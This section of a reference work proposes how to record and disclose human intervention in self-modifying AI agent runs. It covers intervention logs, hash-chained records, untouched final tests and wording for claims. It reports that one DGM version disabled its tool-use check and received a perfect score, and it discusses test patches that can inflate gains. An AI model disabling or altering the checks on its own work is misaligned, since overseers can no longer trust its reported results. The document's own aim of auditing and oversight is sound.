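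The mathematicians who did the work fill in the card. Other mathematicians can check the proof, but they can't tell from it who had the idea. The obvious way to overstate the AI's role is to leave out an exchange that gave it a decisive hint, so the raw prompts and answers should accompany the card.

A card can also be accurate but misleading, because it describes one success. In a related project, Google DeepMind researchers ran their system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. They reported progress on 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Human experts judged which candidate answers were correct and new. A card for one of the remaining five could truthfully show no human help with the proof, but readers would still need to know about the 700 attempts and the experts' selection. The same problem arises whenever a team publishes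 the best surviving agent from a self-modifying run.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI system as its main author. On a checklist form, it asked the human authors to rate the AI's share of four kinds of work: forming hypotheses, designing and carrying out experiments, analyzing results, and writing. The four grades ran from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. Reviewers could see the ratings, but these were the authors' own estimates, and the form required no log to support them.

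The percentages are the weak point because it is unclear what they are percentages of. In DGM, people designed the experiment and language models wrote nearly all the code changes. The checklist puts design and implementation in one category, so a team could defend almost any grade. Counting something concrete, such as commits, doesn't solve this. Hope made 94.2% of the commits to its own code, just under the conference's 95% threshold, and could cross it by splitting the same edits into smaller commits.

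California's disengagement reports are closer to an intervention log. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each time the automation failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Each entry gives the date, the type of road, the cause, and whether the car or a person ended the automated driving. Companies also report the miles they drove, so readers can calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

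Companies count their own disengagements, and the department publishes their reports. A company can lower its rate by driving on easy roads, or by deciding that a takeover was for comfort and not for safety. Small counts make comparisons even less reliable. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles and Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million. Baidu's rate was therefore lower, at one per 18,000 miles compared with Waymo's one per 13,000. But even if the roads had been equally hard, six events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on more specific events, such as system failures and vehicles that get stuck.

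The useful part of these reports is the individual entry, which gives the cause and circumstances. Reports on self-modifying runs could include similar entries and list interventions alongside the number of iterations. Ranking systems by interventions per iteration would repeat a mistake that is easy to make with the Baidu figures.

### A minimum record

The record below is this reference's own synthesis and not an existing standard. Each part answers a question that the published papers leave open.

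| Part | What to record | What an outsider can check | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen start | Starting code, change instructions, outer loop, tests, model versions and settings | Whether people changed the set-up after seeing results | DGM's public code and prompts |
| Plan | Number of runs, budget, rules for stopping, restarting and retesting, and which result will be the headline | Whether people stopped or restarted a run because of its scores | Ouroboros's manifests for benchmark tests |
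| List of runs | Every run started, including preliminary ones, with its cost and how it ended | How often the method works | AIDE²'s three complete runs |
| Intervention log | Every human act during a run, with the reason and the state before and after | What people changed, and which versions inherited it | None of the five systems |
| All versions | Code, parent, scores and the model output behind each edit, including for pruned versions | Whether a model wrote each change | DGM's folder of model output |
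| Final test | Starting and final agents on tasks that influenced no decision | How much of the gain was luck in selection | AIDE²'s four outside benchmarks |

Before launch, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the starting code, which is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. The team can then release the code a year later, and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed.

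The same method protects the log. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash of the one before it:

h_k = H(entry_k, h_(k−1))

Here H is the hash function. If someone deletes entry 5, the hash in entry 6 no longer matches. The team could still rewrite the chain from entry 5 onward, so it should store the latest hash with an outside service every day.

A team could also game its plans by filing ten of them, each naming a different headline result, and revealing only the one whose result came true. A public registry that shows how many plans a team has filed would expose this, even without showing their contents.

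Tests belong in the frozen start because a change to them can look like progress. In AIDE², the scoring program for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed. AIDE₈₅, the final agent, contains a patch that prevents this, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. The repair may well have been correct, but if it raised the score on that task, part of the gain over the starting agent comes from a better test. A fair comparison would score the starting agent again with the patch in place. This applies whether a person or an agent wrote the patch, so the record should include every change to a test.

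ELITE's results show why the final test needs tasks the run has not used. Ren and colleagues also ran DGM, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model, and used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide it. They tested the final agents on two other benchmarks. All figures are averages over three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
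| DGM, guided by scores on the Pro tasks | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| ELITE, guided by no task scores | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM gained 26.7 points on the tasks that guided it and nothing on the other two benchmarks. Luck in selection can't be the main reason, because ELITE gained nearly as much on the same 60 tasks without seeing any scores. DGM's agents may instead have become specialized in the kind of work SWE-bench Pro requires. A test on fresh Pro tasks would help separate the two explanations. Ideally, a report should include both fresh tasks of the same kind and tasks of another kind.

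#### Cost

The largest added expense of an auditable DGM run would have been the final test. The starting and final agents could have been tested on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the run left unused. At about $5.80 per task for each agent, this would have cost around $3,500, or 16% of the cost of the run. The standard error of the gain would have been about 3.7 points, which is small enough to confirm a 30-point gain.

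Storing the full text of a run takes little disk space. Ren and colleagues estimate that their DGM runs used 2.9 billion tokens each. At four characters per token, that is about 12 gigabytes of text, and much of it is probably the same context sent repeatedly. ELITE used about 80 million tokens, or a third of a gigabyte.

The time people spend is harder to estimate. Someone has to remove passwords and private data from the logs before release. Razzhigaev and colleagues do this with a program and then run an independent check that nothing remains. Recording an intervention takes a few minutes, and the outer loop can fill in most of the fields.

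#### Trade secrets

A company may not want to publish its agent. Weco AI has reason for caution, since its production agent wrote every edit in the main AIDE² run. It could publish hashes of the secret parts and let an auditor inspect the parts themselves under a confidentiality agreement. Readers couldn't repeat the run and would have to trust the auditor, so the report should name the auditor and list what the auditor saw.

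The number of runs, how each ended, and the number of interventions of each type reveal almost nothing about an agent's design, so protecting trade secrets doesn't justify withholding them.

#### Missing entries

The log shouldn't depend on memory alone, because people forget things, especially when they are dealing with a crashed server at night. The outer loop can open an entry automatically whenever someone stops the program, edits a file or overrides a decision, and stay paused until that person gives a reason.

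An outsider can also look for gaps. For each version, a program can take the parent's code, apply the edit in the model's recorded output, and compare the result with the stored child:

parent code + recorded edit = child code

An auditor can check for undeclared runs by comparing the model provider's bills with the runs the team declares, and the team should explain any mismatch in the log. If a team declares one run that cost $22,000 but the provider charged $66,000, the auditor should ask about the other $44,000.

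A log can miss informal human input. If a colleague suggests a new rule over lunch and the researcher adds it to the prompt the next day, the log will show the edit but may not show where the idea came from. The log can have a field for the source of an idea, but people have to fill it in honestly. A careful record therefore establishes only a minimum amount of human help.

### A sample log of three entries

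The entries below are invented. They come from the third of five planned runs of a system like DGM, in which the outer loop tests each version on 60 tasks.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 02:10 | 6 March, 09:40 | 9 March, 14:25 |
| Iteration | 22 | 31 | 47 |
| Person | Operator A | Engineer B | Researcher C |
| What happened | Model provider was down for 50 minutes; 14 test tasks timed out | Model provider rejects a setting in a tool definition, so the agent can't start | Best score hasn't risen for 12 iterations |
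| Action | Repeated all 14 tasks | Removed the setting from all three versions that had it | Added a sentence to the change instruction asking for better ways to run tests |
| State before | Version 22 at 31.7% | Three versions unusable, no scores | Best version at 43.3%; instruction 1 |
| State after | Version 22 at 38.3% | Versions in archive at 30.0%, 33.3% and 41.7% | Instruction 2 from iteration 48; a copy of the run continues with instruction 1 |
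| Scores known to the person | Yes | None existed | Yes |
| Covered by the plan | Yes, rule on outages | No | No |
| Source of the idea | Plan | Error message | Own reading of the logs |

In entry 1, the operator knew that version 22 had done badly, and repeating the tasks raised its score by four tasks. The plan required a repeat of every task hit by an outage, whatever the version's score. The repeats would be suspicious if the operator had been free to choose what to repeat.

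Engineer B's repair is a harder case. Rescuing one of DGM's 39 discarded versions by hand would have given its lineage a chance that the other 38 never got. Engineer B avoided favoring one lineage by repairing every version with the same fault before any of them had a score. If the engineer had repaired only the version that later reached 41.7%, because its idea looked good, the entry would describe a choice between lineages.

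The change in entry 3 affects every later version, so a copy of the run continues with the old instruction for comparison.

Outsiders should also be able to trace the effects of interventions. Each later version can carry a mark for the interventions in its lineage. A repair may still have affected a final agent that has no marks, because the outer loop sometimes chose rescued versions as parents instead of others, which changed which other lineages could grow.

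### Wording for three kinds of claim

The usual vocabulary is too loose for reporting human input. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover fundamentally different ambitions. They sort the papers by what the system improves and by how far people remain in the loop. A single run needs a finer description, because people may be out of the loop for most of it but intervene twice.

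The wording below is again this reference's own proposal.

| Claim | When it applies | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched after launch | People changed nothing in the agent, instructions, outer loop, tests or set of surviving versions. They may have restarted machines or repeated tests under rules in the plan. | "People built the starting agent and set the rules. After launch, nobody changed the agent, the rules, the tests or the choice of versions." |
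| Repaired but not steered | People fixed faults that stopped something from working. They treated every version with the same fault alike, and didn't choose between working ideas. | "People repaired [number] faults during the run, listed in the log. They did not choose what the agent tried or which working versions survived." |
| Steered | People suggested changes, altered the goal or instructions, or kept and removed versions by judgment. | "People and the agent developed this version together. People made [number] decisions about its direction, listed in the log." |

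For every claim, a report should also state how many runs the team started, including preliminary ones, and which of them produced the result. Saying that a run was "untouched after launch" means little if the team launched 20 runs and picked one.

The sample run counts as untouched after launch until entry 2, as repaired but not steered from then until entry 3, and as steered after that. The copy with the old instruction still counts as repaired but not steered. A team can therefore preserve a result with less human intervention by copying the run before it steps in.

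DGM's SWE-bench run would count as untouched if Zhang and colleagues' phrase means that nobody changed anything after launch, and AIDE²'s main run would count if "autonomous" means the same. Lenat plainly steered EURISKO. Razzhigaev and colleagues' Hope is also steered under this wording, because people propose new abilities to it, though the agent can turn them down. The papers on SICA and ELITE don't settle the question, so a reader should leave those runs unclassified rather than assume the most flattering category.

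Repair and steering can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent keeps failing because its file-reading tool is too slow, and an engineer speeds up the tool. The engineer may consider this a repair, but the tool already worked, and the run is supposed to find improvements like this itself. A practical rule is to count a change as a repair only if it restores something that worked before or that should work according to the frozen start, and to count any improvement to a working part as steering.

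### Oversight and the case for co-improvement

Labels like these could do harm if researchers prize them too much. A researcher who sees an agent cheating on its tests might let it continue so that the run still counts as "untouched after launch". Similarly, a company that wants to report few disengagements in its driverless cars has a reason to prefer safety drivers who hesitate to take over.

The strongest defense of human involvement is a position paper from Meta's research laboratory FAIR. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that researchers shouldn't try to remove people from the loop. They want AI systems that are good at doing research with people, so that each improves the other. Foerster also worked on *Hyperagents*, so the argument comes from within the field.

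Weston and Foerster argue, in part, that people and AI systems working together should find the next major advance in AI sooner than either would alone, because they are currently good at different things. Major advances have tended to combine new data with new methods, as when the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures. Researchers went through many dead ends to find these combinations. Weston and Foerster answer the objection that researchers already use AI this way by saying that skills improve most when developers aim for them, as coding did when companies worked on it. They propose benchmarks and training data for research collaboration, from choosing a problem to analyzing errors.

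The other part is about safety. An autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, and people who take part at every step have more chances to notice this. They can also see more of how the work was done and change its direction.

Weston and Foerster report no experiment. The evidence on speed from other projects is mixed. AIDE²'s final agent outscored Weco's human-tuned one, although the human-tuned agent wrote the edits. Human directions helped in the study by Wen and colleagues but made no clear difference in a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. None of these projects compared an autonomous run with a real collaboration on the same budget.

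The safety argument has better support. In DGM's side experiment on faked tool use, the outer loop gave a perfect score to a version that had only disabled the check, and people recognized it as a cheat. An honest report of that experiment has to include this human judgment, which should not count against the work.

Disclosure rules can avoid penalizing human oversight. Watching a run, for any length of time, should never affect its label. Stopping a run for safety shouldn't count as steering either, provided that the report lists the run and why it ended. If the team then changes the agent and continues, it should label the run "steered", and funders and reviewers should treat that label as a description of the method, not a lower grade. Weston and Foerster would presumably want more runs to be steered.

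They also have reason to want the log, because they argue for reproducible research with openly published results. A claim that people and an AI system did better together is as hard to check as a claim that the system did it alone. With a good record, a team could let a researcher steer one copy of a run, leave another copy alone, spend the same amount on each, and test both final agents on the same tasks, which neither run had used.
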